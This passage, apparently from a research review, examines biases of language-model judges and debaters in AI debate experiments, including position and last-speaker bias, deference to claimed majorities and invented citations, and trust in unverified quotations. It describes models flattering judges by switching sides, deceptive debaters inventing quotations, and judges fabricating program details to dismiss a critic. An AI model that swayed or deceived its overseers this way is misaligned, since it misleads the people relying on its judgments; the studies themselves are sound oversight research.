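Farzi and colleagues also report that 26.8% of the verdicts that had blamed the attacker switched to blaming someone else when the judge could see the attack, and 40.6% did when it couldn't. These figures include random changes, since the models sampled their answers. On the yes-or-no question with the attack hidden, 17.1% of the "yes" verdicts switched, even though the overall share of "yes" answers changed by less than a percentage point.

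Labeling an innocent speaker "Me" appeared to make judges more accurate. In two-person conversations, it raised the share that correctly named the attacker by 13.1 percentage points when the attack was shown and 16.2 when it was hidden. With six speakers, the gain was almost zero. Farzi and colleagues explain that when there are two speakers, a judge that avoids blaming "Me" has only one person left to blame. A debate also has two speakers, so the same bias would help the honest debater when it is labeled "Me" and hurt it when its opponent is.

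The judges may not have been siding with the user. To blame the user, a judge had to answer "Me", and judges may have given that answer less often because it could sound like the model accusing itself, or because it is an unlikely reply for a chatbot. The label had a clear effect only on the two questions that allowed "Me" as an answer, and almost none on the yes-or-no question. Farzi and colleagues attribute this pattern to how subjective the questions are, but when the attack was shown, Llama's drop was larger on the question of who made it than on the more subjective question of blame. Keeping "Me" in the transcript but having judges answer "first speaker" or "second speaker" would help test whether the wording of the answer caused the effect.

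### Claimed majorities and invented citations

A judge may defer to a crowd or to an apparent authority. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) included both biases in CALM, a benchmark of 12 biases in model judges. To simulate a majority, they added a line such as "90% believe that R1 is better", where R1 is one of the two answers. To simulate an authority, they attached an invented source, such as a book reference, to an answer. Each test used 150 pairs of answers.

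CALM also measures how often verdicts change when nothing changes, and when the prompt contains an irrelevant remark, for example that R1 loves eating pasta. These two figures are useful controls. The shares of verdicts that changed were:

| Judge | Nothing added | Irrelevant remark | Claimed majority | Invented citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9.4% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 14.4% | 27.1% | 36.2% | 15.4% |
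| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 21.0% | 20.9% | 21.3% |
| GLM-4 | 11.6% | 18.6% | 31.0% | 20.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 8.5% | 12.2% | 39.0% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 9.6% | 21.5% | 29.0% | 22.1% |

Most judges seem easily swayed by majorities and citations when compared with the "nothing added" column, but less so when compared with the irrelevant remark. For GPT-4o, the claimed majority changed no more verdicts than the irrelevant remark did, and invented citations rarely changed many more than the remark with any judge. The effect of a majority is convincing for Claude 3.5 and fairly clear for GLM-4. Differences of a few points mean little, because the two controls used a larger set of pairs and the figures count changes in either direction, including any away from the majority.

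A majority can be legitimate evidence, particularly here, since the pairs came from datasets of preferred and rejected answers. If the judges had treated it as evidence, a larger majority should have moved them further, but Ye and colleagues found that the claimed percentage made no significant difference. The cue was also not hard to notice, since Claude 3.5 identified the claimed majority in 92% of cases when they asked it to look for bias in the prompts.

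### Recent frontier models

The CALM judges date from 2024 or earlier. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested much newer models: GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models answered multiple-choice questions instead of judging others' answers, so the results apply to judges only indirectly.

Shapira and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer, changing only the source of the claim. Models followed an expert or a reference work far more often than they followed the user, and they followed a source more often as its stated record of accuracy improved. When a trustworthy source and the user backed different wrong answers, models that switched usually sided with the source. However, an unsupported claim was still more effective when it came from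 the user than when it came from a neutral third party. The difference between those two effects is a better measure of deference to users than the total number of changed answers.

The researchers also told the models that either the user or only a private grader would see the answer. The user's mistaken belief had about the same effect in both cases. This is evidence against the idea that models agree only when the user can approve. But it doesn't rule out training as the cause, because a habit learned from users' approval could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

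A model that resists the user can also resist well-supported claims. In a test where half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 is much less sycophantic by the first measure, but it barely distinguishes an unsupported opinion from a well-supported claim. An honest debater might therefore struggle to correct it when it acts as a judge.

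Experiments on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, suggest that this trade-off has a common cause inside the model. Shapira and colleagues removed 1,000 weights, about one in ten million, chosen only for their role in deference to users. General performance hardly changed and the models became less sycophantic, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers instead selected weights for their role in following reliable sources, about a third matched the first set. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours depend on only some of the same weights. These corrections relied on the source's reputation, and a judge may respond differently to an argument it can check for itself.

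## Debates with known answers: the biases measured in judged debates

Experimenters test a judge on whole debates by choosing questions with known answers, assigning each debater a side and scoring the verdicts against the truth. They can then check whether the judge's mistakes vary with the order of the speeches, the model that wrote them or the presence of unsupported claims. Position, authorship and deference can all affect the judge at once, so each is harder to isolate than in tests on short answers.

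The answer key also has to be right. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe their earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. After a debate, the judge accepted 90% of the solutions marked as incorrect, compared with 30% when it saw only the solution. They traced the difference to the benchmark, where some tests reject code that meets the written specification, so a judge that correctly accepts such code is scored as wrong. An automated review later flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

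### Debates about a hidden text

Khan and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind, using models from 2023. Their questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and were about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. The debaters could read the story but the judge couldn't. The wrong answer was the one that human readers had found most tempting, so both debaters had a plausible answer to defend.

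Each debate had three rounds of simultaneous speeches of up to 150 words each. When a debater quoted the story, a program checked whether the exact words appeared in it and marked the quotation as verified or unverified. Consultants could write 300 words per speech, so the judge read about as much in a consultancy as in a debate.

With GPT-4-Turbo in every role, the judge found the right answer in 76% of debates and 54% of consultancies. It was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story, and 48% when it saw only the question and the two answers. Its prior beliefs were therefore no better than guesses, though it may still have leaned towards one answer on particular questions.

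To tailor their speeches to the judge, the debaters also wrote up to 32 drafts of each, and another copy of GPT-4-Turbo picked the most persuasive one without seeing the story. In debates, this selection helped the correct side more than the incorrect one, and the judge became more accurate. In consultancies, it helped incorrect consultants more than correct ones, and accuracy fell.

### Swapping the order of a whole debate

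The debaters spoke simultaneously, so no speech replied to another in the same round and the order could be swapped. Their prompts never mentioned a name or letter, so the same speeches could appear under either label. In the swapped transcript, answer A became answer B and its debater moved from first to second in every round. The swap therefore measures the combined effect of position and label.

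GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest position bias of the judges in every protocol, and GPT-4-Turbo had a smaller one. GPT-4-Base, a version without chat training, always chose answer A. Khan and colleagues plotted the biases for only 47 questions and gave no exact figures, so the ranking of the judges is more useful than any estimate of how large their biases were.

They describe human judges inconsistently, saying in one place that people have minimal position bias compared with the models and in another that people have about as much as GPT-4-Turbo. Human judges were more biased when they had no transcript to read, as the log-odds formula predicts for a judge with little other evidence.

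Khan and colleagues expected GPT-4-Turbo to be unsure of the verdicts that a swap reversed. It was less confident in them on average, but in "25% of the total cases" it remained over 98% confident even though the swap had reversed its choice. They don't say whether the total is all debates or only the reversed verdicts. The second seems likelier in context and would make the problem rarer. The first would mean that GPT-4-Turbo reversed itself with near certainty in a quarter of all debates. The judge's overall accuracy doesn't show which they meant, because a judge that reversed a quarter of its verdicts would still be right in one of the two orders on those debates and could average up to 87.5%.

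Discarding the judge's unsure verdicts wouldn't remove position bias. If the judge was at least 98% sure of opposite answers in the two orders, the pull towards one position on that debate was at least 3.9 in log-odds, enough to outweigh almost any argument. This probably overstates the bias in the main experiments, because the confidence figures came from a prompt that required an immediate "A" or "B", while the ordinary judge prompt let the model reason first.

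GPT-4-Turbo was also consistently overconfident on the transcripts that people judged, while people were underconfident in debates. The comparison isn't quite fair to the model, because people had practised with a calibration game for an hour or two and couldn't enter a probability above 95%. That limit would make a person who was certain and right look slightly underconfident.

### Trust in unverified quotations

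Khan and colleagues instructed the judge to trust only verified quotations. To test whether it obeyed, they relabeled one side's verified quotations as unverified in debates on 150 questions, without changing the wording. With their first judge prompt, accuracy stayed about the same whichever side they relabeled, so the judge was evidently ignoring the labels.

They then rewrote the prompt to explain the quotation system more clearly and to have the judge consider it while reasoning. Accuracy was now high when only the incorrect debater's quotations were unverified and low when only the correct debater's were, as would be expected if the judge used the marks.

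Khan and colleagues classify the judge's trust in unverified quotations as sycophancy. This resembles deference, since the judge accepts a quotation on the debater's word. But a judge that misunderstood the marks would make the same mistake without deferring to anyone, and that would explain the success of a clearer prompt at least as well. The evidence for deference would be stronger if the judge had trusted a quotation more when a debater insisted on it.

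The error probably doesn't affect both sides equally, even in self-play. The incorrect debater has fewer genuine quotations to choose from, so it has more reason to invent some. In a separate test, judges were most accurate when the debaters could only quote the story, less accurate when the debaters could also argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Free argument apparently helped the incorrect debater more than the correct one.

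### Judges in a tournament with their own model

Khan and colleagues looked for egocentric bias in their cross-play tournament of 20 debaters, which they built from four models with different ways of selecting or revising drafts. GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo each judged the same matches. Some rankings changed with the judge, but Khan and colleagues saw no clear sign that judges ranked their own model's debaters higher.

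Their published win rates support this. In four matches between GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, GPT-4-Turbo's average win rate was 53% when it was the judge and 54% when Claude was. GPT-3.5-Turbo seems at first to be an exception:

| Match | GPT-3.5-Turbo judging | Claude 2.1 judging | GPT-4-Turbo judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo's wins against a top GPT-4-Turbo debater | 30% | 25% | 18% |
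| A stronger GPT-3.5-Turbo debater's wins against a weaker one | 64% | 73% | 77% |

In the first row, GPT-3.5-Turbo's debater did best with its own model as the judge. Egocentric bias could explain this, but so could a judge that has trouble telling good arguments from bad ones. Such a judge pulls every win rate towards 50%, which helps weak debaters, including its own. The second row fits this explanation, because GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge also produced the closest result there, where both debaters were GPT-3.5-Turbo and authorship couldn't matter.

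A judge's preferences can also affect a tournament if the same model selects the debaters' drafts. GPT-4-Turbo picked the drafts for the Claude 2.1 debaters that used selection, and these debaters generally ranked higher when GPT-4-Turbo judged than when Claude did. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the model that selects the arguments and the model that judges them, which an experimenter would miss by checking only which model wrote each speech.

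### Concessions and inflated accuracy

Debaters and consultants often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer, even when their prompt told them not to. Khan and colleagues attribute this to RLHF, which encourages honesty. A concession gives the judge the answer, so it raises a protocol's measured accuracy without improving the judging. If the wrong side conceded every time, a judge with a severe bias could still score 100%.

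Small changes to a prompt affected how often models conceded. Rewording part of the consultant's prompt led it to concede on another 3% of questions. Giving the incorrect debater advice on how to deceive raised the judge's accuracy, usually because the debater admitted that its answer was wrong. Khan and colleagues therefore gave both sides the same prompt, and chose prompts by debaters' win rate, which penalises concessions, instead of by the judge's accuracy.

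### The last speaker and the labels

In the experiments on hidden texts, the debaters gave their speeches simultaneously, so neither had the last word and the results can't show how much it matters. Liu, Liu and He (2024), a different team from the one that ran the detective-story debates, studied this in debates between people in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge exchanges from debate.org, a website where one user argued for a motion and another against it over several rounds. Motions like these often have no known correct answer, so they used the audience's vote as the reference and kept only debates that one side had won by more than two votes.

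The test for bias used 1,300 debates, selected so that the last speaker had won exactly half of them. A judge that reproduced the audience's verdicts would therefore pick the last speaker 50% of the time. With the sides labelled A and B, GPT-3.5 picked the last speaker in 816 of 1,284 verdicts, or 64%. With three other pairs of labels, the share was between 63% and 67%. On the log-odds scale, 64% is a bias of about 0.6 towards the last speaker. GPT-4 also favoured the last speaker.

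This preference may be reasonable, since speaking last can be a real advantage. In the wider collection, always picking the last speaker would have matched the audience's verdict 68% of the time, so a judge that couldn't decide a debate on its merits would do well to guess the last speaker. The audience may also have been biased toward the last speaker. The balanced sample shows only that GPT-3.5 picked the last speaker more often than the audience did in those debates.

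The sides' labels also affected the verdict. When the sides were called "1" and "−1", GPT-3.5 named "−1" as the winner 76% of the time, including in most of the debates where "1" had spoken last. It also preferred "B" to "A". Finally, it tended to pick whichever side the final question listed second, regardless of who had spoken last, so swapping only the speeches would not reveal this bias.

After Liu and colleagues randomised both the labels and the order of the options, GPT-3.5 still favoured the side arguing for the motion. They compare this to confirmation bias and suggest that the model tends to agree with the statement under debate. This is close to sycophancy, although the model agrees with a motion rather than a person. The tendency was less obvious in GPT-4.

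GPT-3.5 also had trouble with the task itself. When the models were asked to name the loser instead of the winner, GPT-3.5's agreement with the audience fell from 82% to 38%, while GPT-4's fell only from 84% to 81%. GPT-3.5 understood the instructions too poorly to be a good guide to how current judges behave.

### When the judge can see the problem

A judge that can't read the story has to get its evidence from the debaters, so debate may help simply by giving it quotations. Khan and colleagues removed this advantage by using general-knowledge questions, and Claude 2 was no more accurate after reading arguments by two GPT-4 debaters than when it answered alone.

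In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested weak judges with strong debaters on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. They used an unaided judge to check whether debate adds anything to what the judge already knows, and open consultancy to check whether consultancy does badly only because the consultant has to defend falsehoods. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate improved on consultancy by less than in the hidden-text experiments, with weak or no effects where the judge could see the problem. These controls compare protocols but don't isolate a bias. A judge might do worse in consultancy because it defers to the consultant or because nobody shows it the opposing evidence.

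Elasky and colleagues made a similar comparison in their own experiments on 976 programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, writes a solution. Another copy, the critic, decides whether it agrees and gives its reasons. After two rounds of simultaneous speeches, a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

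The critic is free to agree, so this isn't a debate in the strict sense, in which both sides have assigned answers. The advantage is that nobody has to defend an answer they believe is wrong, and neither protocol gains from forced concessions. The results for the five pairs of models were:

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | Wrong solutions endorsed, as a share of all verdicts |
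|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 13.5% → 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 13.3% → 14.9% |

Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Let *R* be the number of right solutions the judge accepts, *W* the number of wrong ones it rejects and *E* the number of mistakes it makes. Then

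macro-F1 = ½[2*R*/(2*R* + *E*) + 2*W*/(2*W* + *E*)].

A judge that accepted everything would be right 74% of the time on the larger Qwen pair, but its *W* would be zero and its macro-F1 only about 42%. The measure also makes the gains look larger than accuracy does. For that pair, the 14-point gain corresponds to a fall in the judge's error rate from 19.5% to 12.1%.

In the three pairs that benefited, false endorsements fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all verdicts. The proposers were wrong on 26% to 40% of the tasks, so the drop is larger as a share of wrong solutions. The judges endorsed roughly 49% to 70% of wrong solutions in consultancy and 22% to 47% in debate. They rejected correct solutions about as rarely in debate as in consultancy.

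The size of the gain depends on the judge and its prompt. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0, because consultancy improved while debate stayed about the same. The original prompt warned the judge that the proposer's defence might be biased and told it to construct its own test. These instructions seem to have made it worse at judging a solution without a critic. When the judge was as large as the debaters, the gain was 3.3 points with the original prompt and a non-significant 1.9 with the simpler one.

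Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairs that benefited, removing the later speeches left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. Speaking last therefore apparently mattered little here, but the critic always responded after the proposer's solution, so the effect of its position can't be separated from the effect of its role.

### Over-endorsement in consultancy

In four of the five pairs, at least three quarters of the judge's mistakes in consultancy came from endorsing wrong solutions. The exception was the pair with the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, at 56%. This could be sycophancy towards the consultant, but there are other explanations.

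One is that most solutions were right. A judge that can't decide should lean towards accepting a solution if it knows that the proposer is right 60% to 74% of the time. To see what the consultant's speeches add to this, Elasky and colleagues also had the judge assess the solution without them:

| Judge | Wrong solutions endorsed, without → with the speeches | Right solutions rejected, without → with the speeches |
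|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 13.3% → 18.3% | 10.8% → 0.8% |
| Opus 4.5, puzzles | 16.0% → 27.7% | 21.0% → 2.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B, code | 13.0% → 13.5% | 3.7% → 4.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 17.0% → 16.0% | 4.7% → 3.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 11.3% → 13.3% | 13.8% → 10.3% |

On the puzzles, the speeches made both judges more likely to endorse a solution, whether it was right or wrong. Opus 4.5 changed 39 verdicts from rejection to endorsement and only 3 the other way. Its total error rate still fell, from 37.0% to 30.3%, because it had rejected so many right solutions before the speeches. In the log-odds formula, this shift appears as a pull towards acceptance, though some of the pull came from useful explanations of solutions that the judge hadn't understood. On code, the speeches had little effect on the two larger judges, so their over-endorsement must come mainly from their reading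 of the solution.

Another possible cause is that the judge prefers text from related models, since the judge and the debaters come from the same family in every pair. This preference would cancel out when the proposer and critic are the same model, but in consultancy it could only help the proposer. Testing a judge from another family would show whether this preference contributes.

The hidden-text experiments suggest that missing evidence is a large part of the problem for human judges. Khan and colleagues reviewed the consultancies that human judges got wrong. In 74% of them, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of an incorrect consultant, while in only 14% the judge had agreed with the consultant without plausible evidence. An incorrect consultant could quote only the passages that supported its answer, and the judge could not tell what it had left out.

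Consultancy became more accurate when model judges asked more rounds of questions. Khan and colleagues suggest that asking questions makes the judge less sycophantic. But correct consultants also became less persuasive, so the judges seem to have become more sceptical in general. More scepticism helps a judge that accepts too many claims, even if the judge gets no better at telling true claims from false ones.

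Adding a second consultant didn't reproduce the benefit of a critic either. In two Qwen pairs, Elasky and colleagues had two consultants independently solve the problem and each defend its own solution. The larger judge improved by 2.1 points, which was not significant, and the smaller one got 5.6 points worse.

### Checking a claim or taking it as testimony

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a critic to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than summarise them as testimony. Both conditions held in the three pairs that benefited and failed in the other two, so these five pairs can't show which condition matters more.

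One programming problem asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the Qwen judge traced the examples from the problem statement, found no errors and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge checked the critic's claim by working out the minimum again and trying a three-node case that neither debater had used, then rejected the program.

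In another problem, the correct output for an input of 0 was 1, but the proposer's program printed 4. The critic identified the failing input. The gpt-oss judge wrote in a table that the program handled 0 as a special case, though the program contained no such case, and dismissed the criticism with 99% confidence.

To measure how common each behaviour was, the researchers had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' written verdicts. Among correct verdicts, the share in which the judge had done its own checking was:

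| Judge | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% |

The fall for gpt-oss is too large to be sampling noise, but a single reviewer model produced all the labels, and nobody checked them against human labels. The reviewer also belongs to the same family as the judge with the perfect score. A preference for its own family can't explain the whole pattern, because the larger Qwen judge scored nearly as high. More basically, the reviewer saw only what the judges wrote, and a judge can write a convincing check that contains invented steps or wasn't needed for its verdict.

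Treating a claim as testimony resembles sycophancy when the judge accepts the claim because the critic made it. But a judge can also reject testimony without checking it, as gpt-oss did with the failing input. If that judge deferred to anyone, it was to the proposer. It also did not simply copy its critic in general, since the gpt-oss critic misjudged 20.3% of the solutions and the judge misjudged 16.9%.

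The judges that benefited are harder to interpret than their high checking rates suggest. After hearing the critic, their macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's. Elasky and colleagues infer from this that the judges absorbed the critic's knowledge, but a judge that always copied the critic's verdict would match its score exactly. A better test would keep the critic's verdict fixed but give the judge a valid counterexample, an invalid one or none. A deferential judge would follow the verdict in all three cases, while the response of a judge that checks would depend on the counterexample.

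Encouraging a judge to be independent can lead to the opposite of sycophancy, where the judge wrongly rejects a claim that both debaters correctly accept. In one case, the prompt told the Qwen judge to verify the code independently. The proposer and critic both correctly said that the program worked, but the judge overruled them by inventing a bug that the program explicitly guarded against.

### Direct evidence and inference

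Of these biases, position bias has the most direct evidence in debates. Khan and colleagues swapped whole transcripts, Liu and colleagues measured how much having the last word swayed judges, and Carro and colleagues reported in 2025 that the second speaker had an advantage in sequential debates. But the first two studies used judges from 2023. Norman and colleagues found much smaller biases in most recent frontier models, but those models were comparing short answers, so applying the result to debates is an inference.

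The evidence for sycophancy from debates is suggestive. Trust in unverified quotations and over-endorsement in consultancy both look like deference to a speaker, but both have other plausible explanations. No judge in this section's experiments was told what a user believed, so the expectation that a user's opinion would sway a debate judge rests on the simpler opinion and rebuttal tests.

Egocentric bias has to be divided into a judge's preference for its own answer and its preference for its own text. Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment with real debates gives direct evidence of the first, although the experimenters had prompted the judges' beliefs. The only evidence from debates on the second is the tournament, which showed no clear effect in three older judges. Any larger effect in debates is inferred from the authorship experiments on summaries, code and other short texts.

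The lack of recent evidence on position bias would be the easiest of these gaps to fill, because it would require no new debates. Researchers can take existing transcripts with simultaneous speeches and no names, and show each one to a current judge in both orders.

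## Studies of debaters: siding with the judge and yielding to the opponent

A sycophantic debater may argue for whichever side the judge seems to favour, or it may give in to its opponent. Either way, the judge no longer hears the disagreement that debate depends on.

### Choosing a side to suit the judge

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether debaters side with the judge. The questions had no agreed answer and were mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was the judge.

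To establish what each debater believed, Carro and colleagues asked it 300 questions five times each, required a clear stance in at most 50 words, and took the most common answer as its belief. They then paraphrased the questions and discarded any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145. The models' answers rarely changed between repetitions. Their average scores were between 0.01 and 0.02 on a scale that runs from 0 for perfect consistency to about 1.10 for an even split between the two stances and a refusal. But consistency doesn't prove belief, since a model can repeat a stock answer, and the researchers call their method relatively weak.

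The researchers described a judge whose views conflicted with one model's belief, and that model read the description before choosing its side in a debate. For example, a model that put duty above retribution faced a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side the judge would prefer, but they rarely switched when the prompt didn't describe the judge. The difference was significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, while the two GPT models switched more often in debate.

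The switches may not be sycophancy in the usual sense. The prompt told the model that its goal was to convince the judge and win, so siding with the judge was a sensible way to follow instructions. Debate could still encourage the same behavior, because it also rewards winning. The experiment doesn't show whether the tactic works, since the real judge had no persona and was told to be objective.

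### What assigned sides prevent, and what they cost

If both debaters choose the side the judge already favours, the judge hears no argument against it. The verdict will then usually match the judge's prior belief, however much the debaters know.

In Kenton and colleagues' open debate, only one debater chooses its side, so it always has an opponent. But its choice gives the judge no new information if the debater just copies the judge's first guess. Suppose the debater knows the right answer to 90% of questions and the judge's first guess is right on 60%. If the debater copies that guess instead of following its own belief, it picks the right side 60% of the time instead of 90%.

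Assigning both sides at random solves this problem, but often forces a debater to argue for something it doesn't believe. Khan and colleagues' debaters often conceded when this happened, and Carro and colleagues forbade theirs to concede. A debater that can't switch sides can still flatter the judge in smaller ways, for example by not challenging a misconception the judge holds.

Debaters also seem to be less persuasive when they have to argue against their own beliefs. In simultaneous debates, every pair of models argued both sides of each question, and the judge read each debate in both orders. From the verdicts, the researchers calculated two Elo ratings for each model, one for debates in which it argued for its belief and one for debates in which it argued against it. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their belief. Consultants also won more often when they argued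 for theirs.

Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the side a model believes may just be easier to defend. Some of the questions had one clearly stronger side, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have. If the debaters and the judge all hold the same view on such a question, the debater that argues for its belief has both the better case and a sympathetic judge. The judge's verdicts fit this explanation. Each question produced 24 verdicts in simultaneous debates, with different models arguing each side, and on average 84.5% of them favoured the same stance, compared with about 58% if each verdict were a coin toss.

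A better test would use questions that two models disagree on. If belief itself makes a debater more persuasive, each model should defend its own view better than the other model defends that same view.

Even if debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, this helps the judge only when their beliefs are usually right, just as deferring to a user helps only when the user is usually right. Self-play doesn't cancel this advantage, because both copies hold the same belief and only one argues for it.

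### Persuasiveness and rated quality

The models' less persuasive arguments got higher ratings for quality. Carro and colleagues gave the chat version of GPT-5 pairs of arguments written by the same model on the same question. One argument supported that model's belief and the other opposed it, but GPT-5 wasn't told which was which. It rated the arguments against the model's belief as more relevant, clearer and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). It also found them slightly more aggressive, choosing them as the less attacking of the two 46.4% of the time.

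The researchers suggest that this could resemble human lying, which takes mental effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, but they doubt how far the comparison applies to models. A simpler possibility is that the side with the weaker case needs more explanation and examples, while hardly anyone needs evidence that faking a qualification is wrong.

The two measures also came from different tasks. Haiku chose a winner after reading a whole debate, and GPT-5 compared single arguments taken out of their debates. Still, the split is a reason not to have a judge score speeches for clarity and evidence and give the win to the higher total, since on these questions that could reward the side that neither debater believes.

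### The advantage of speaking second

Carro and colleagues also ran sequential debates, in which each debater spoke three times for about 200 words and the second speaker always had the last word. Each of the six pairs of models held 290 debates. If speaking second made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of them, with a standard deviation of about 8.5. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won far more than 145.

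The exception was o3 against Gemini, the most unequal pair, in which o3 won 76% of the debates. This result is weak evidence for or against the effect. The two models took turns opening, so if o3 had won every debate, the second speaker would have won exactly half.

The researchers attribute the second speaker's advantage to a biased judge, though the chance to reply may have helped that speaker argue better. A more serious problem is that the first speaker chose its side after reading about a judge persona who disagreed with its belief. It therefore often took the side it didn't believe and left the other to its opponent. The real judge didn't share the persona's views, so the second speaker may have won partly because it had the easier side. Reversing the speaking order didn't fix this, because the new first speaker also chose its side with such a judge in mind. Assigning sides randomly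 would give much better evidence.

The format also affected the ranking of the weaker debaters. GPT-4o's rating was well above Gemini's in simultaneous debates (−35 versus −88) but slightly below it in sequential ones (−60 versus −54). o3 led by a wide margin in both formats.

### Mixing agreeable and stubborn agents

A model with no assigned side can abandon its answer entirely when another model disagrees. Most of the evidence on this comes from multi-agent discussion. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy in these systems as excessive agreement that puts harmony above an agent's assigned role. For example, a sycophantic debater gives up a correct answer to match the others, while a sycophantic judge endorses a polished or confident response despite its errors. The "debaters" in the paper's experiments could choose any answer and change it at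 any time, even when a judge made the final decision.

Two or three agents discussed each question for five rounds. The agents were copies of Qwen3-32B, copies of Llama 3.3 70B or a mixture of the two, and the questions came from CommonsenseQA and MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. The main measure, the disagreement collapse rate, covers questions on which the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right. A debate without a judge counts as a collapse unless all the agents end up agreeing on the right answer, while a debate with a judge counts as one only if the verdict is wrong.

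On CommonsenseQA, discussions between two copies of Qwen collapsed 81.7% of the time, and accuracy was 83.6%, compared with 85.5% for one copy alone. Adding a judge reduced the collapse rate to 41.3% and raised accuracy to 86.7%. The fall in the collapse rate exaggerates the improvement. Without a judge, a discussion counts as a collapse even when one agent rightly refuses to give in to a mistaken partner, and a judge that picked at random between one right answer and one wrong one would have a collapse rate of 50%.

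Discussion without a judge did worse than the best single model in 7 of 14 set-ups, while discussion with a judge did better in all 14. The judge was always Qwen3-32B, so it may have contributed knowledge of its own, especially when both debaters were Llama.

Yao and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini score how much each agent merely echoed the others. Across the CommonsenseQA set-ups, these scores correlated at 0.90 with how often agents gave up correct answers, and at 0.64 with the judges' collapse rate. The first correlation is partly due to the scoring prompt, which instructed GPT-5-mini to look for agents that had changed their answers to match others.

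To test different mixes, the researchers wrote eight system prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that values agreement even over accuracy. They tried every combination for two agents on CommonsenseQA, including agents with no such prompt:

| Pair | Combinations | Accuracy with no persona | Range | Notable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Qwen | 45 | 83.6% | 82.0% to 83.9% | Lowest with two peacemakers |
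| Qwen and Llama | 81 | 81.0% | 79.0% to 82.1% | Highest with two troublemakers |

Personas mattered more on MMLU-Pro, where the best and worst combinations for Llama and Qwen were 5.9 points apart. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers because many of their best results came from such mixes. I find their warning against two peacemakers more convincing, because the best of the 45 Qwen combinations scored only about a quarter of a point higher than using no persona, and the best of so many results will look good partly by luck.

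Instructing the judge to be more or less agreeable hardly changed accuracy. This doesn't show that judges resist sycophancy, because an instruction to be agreeable doesn't specify which debater to agree with.

### Discussion compared with thinking again alone

Agents in a discussion see each other's answers, but they also get several attempts at a question, so a gain over a single attempt may come from the extra attempts alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, added controls for this. They formed teams of ten copies of one small model, which answered, revised twice and then voted. In discussion, each agent read the other nine agents' answers and reasoning before revising. In self-correction, it saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, it read reasoning about unrelated problems.

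The tasks were GSM-Hard, school mathematics with awkwardly large numbers, and difficult exam questions from MMLU. Accuracy was:

| Model and task | One agent, one attempt | Discussion | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
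| Qwen2.5-7B, exam questions | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, exam questions | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exam questions | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

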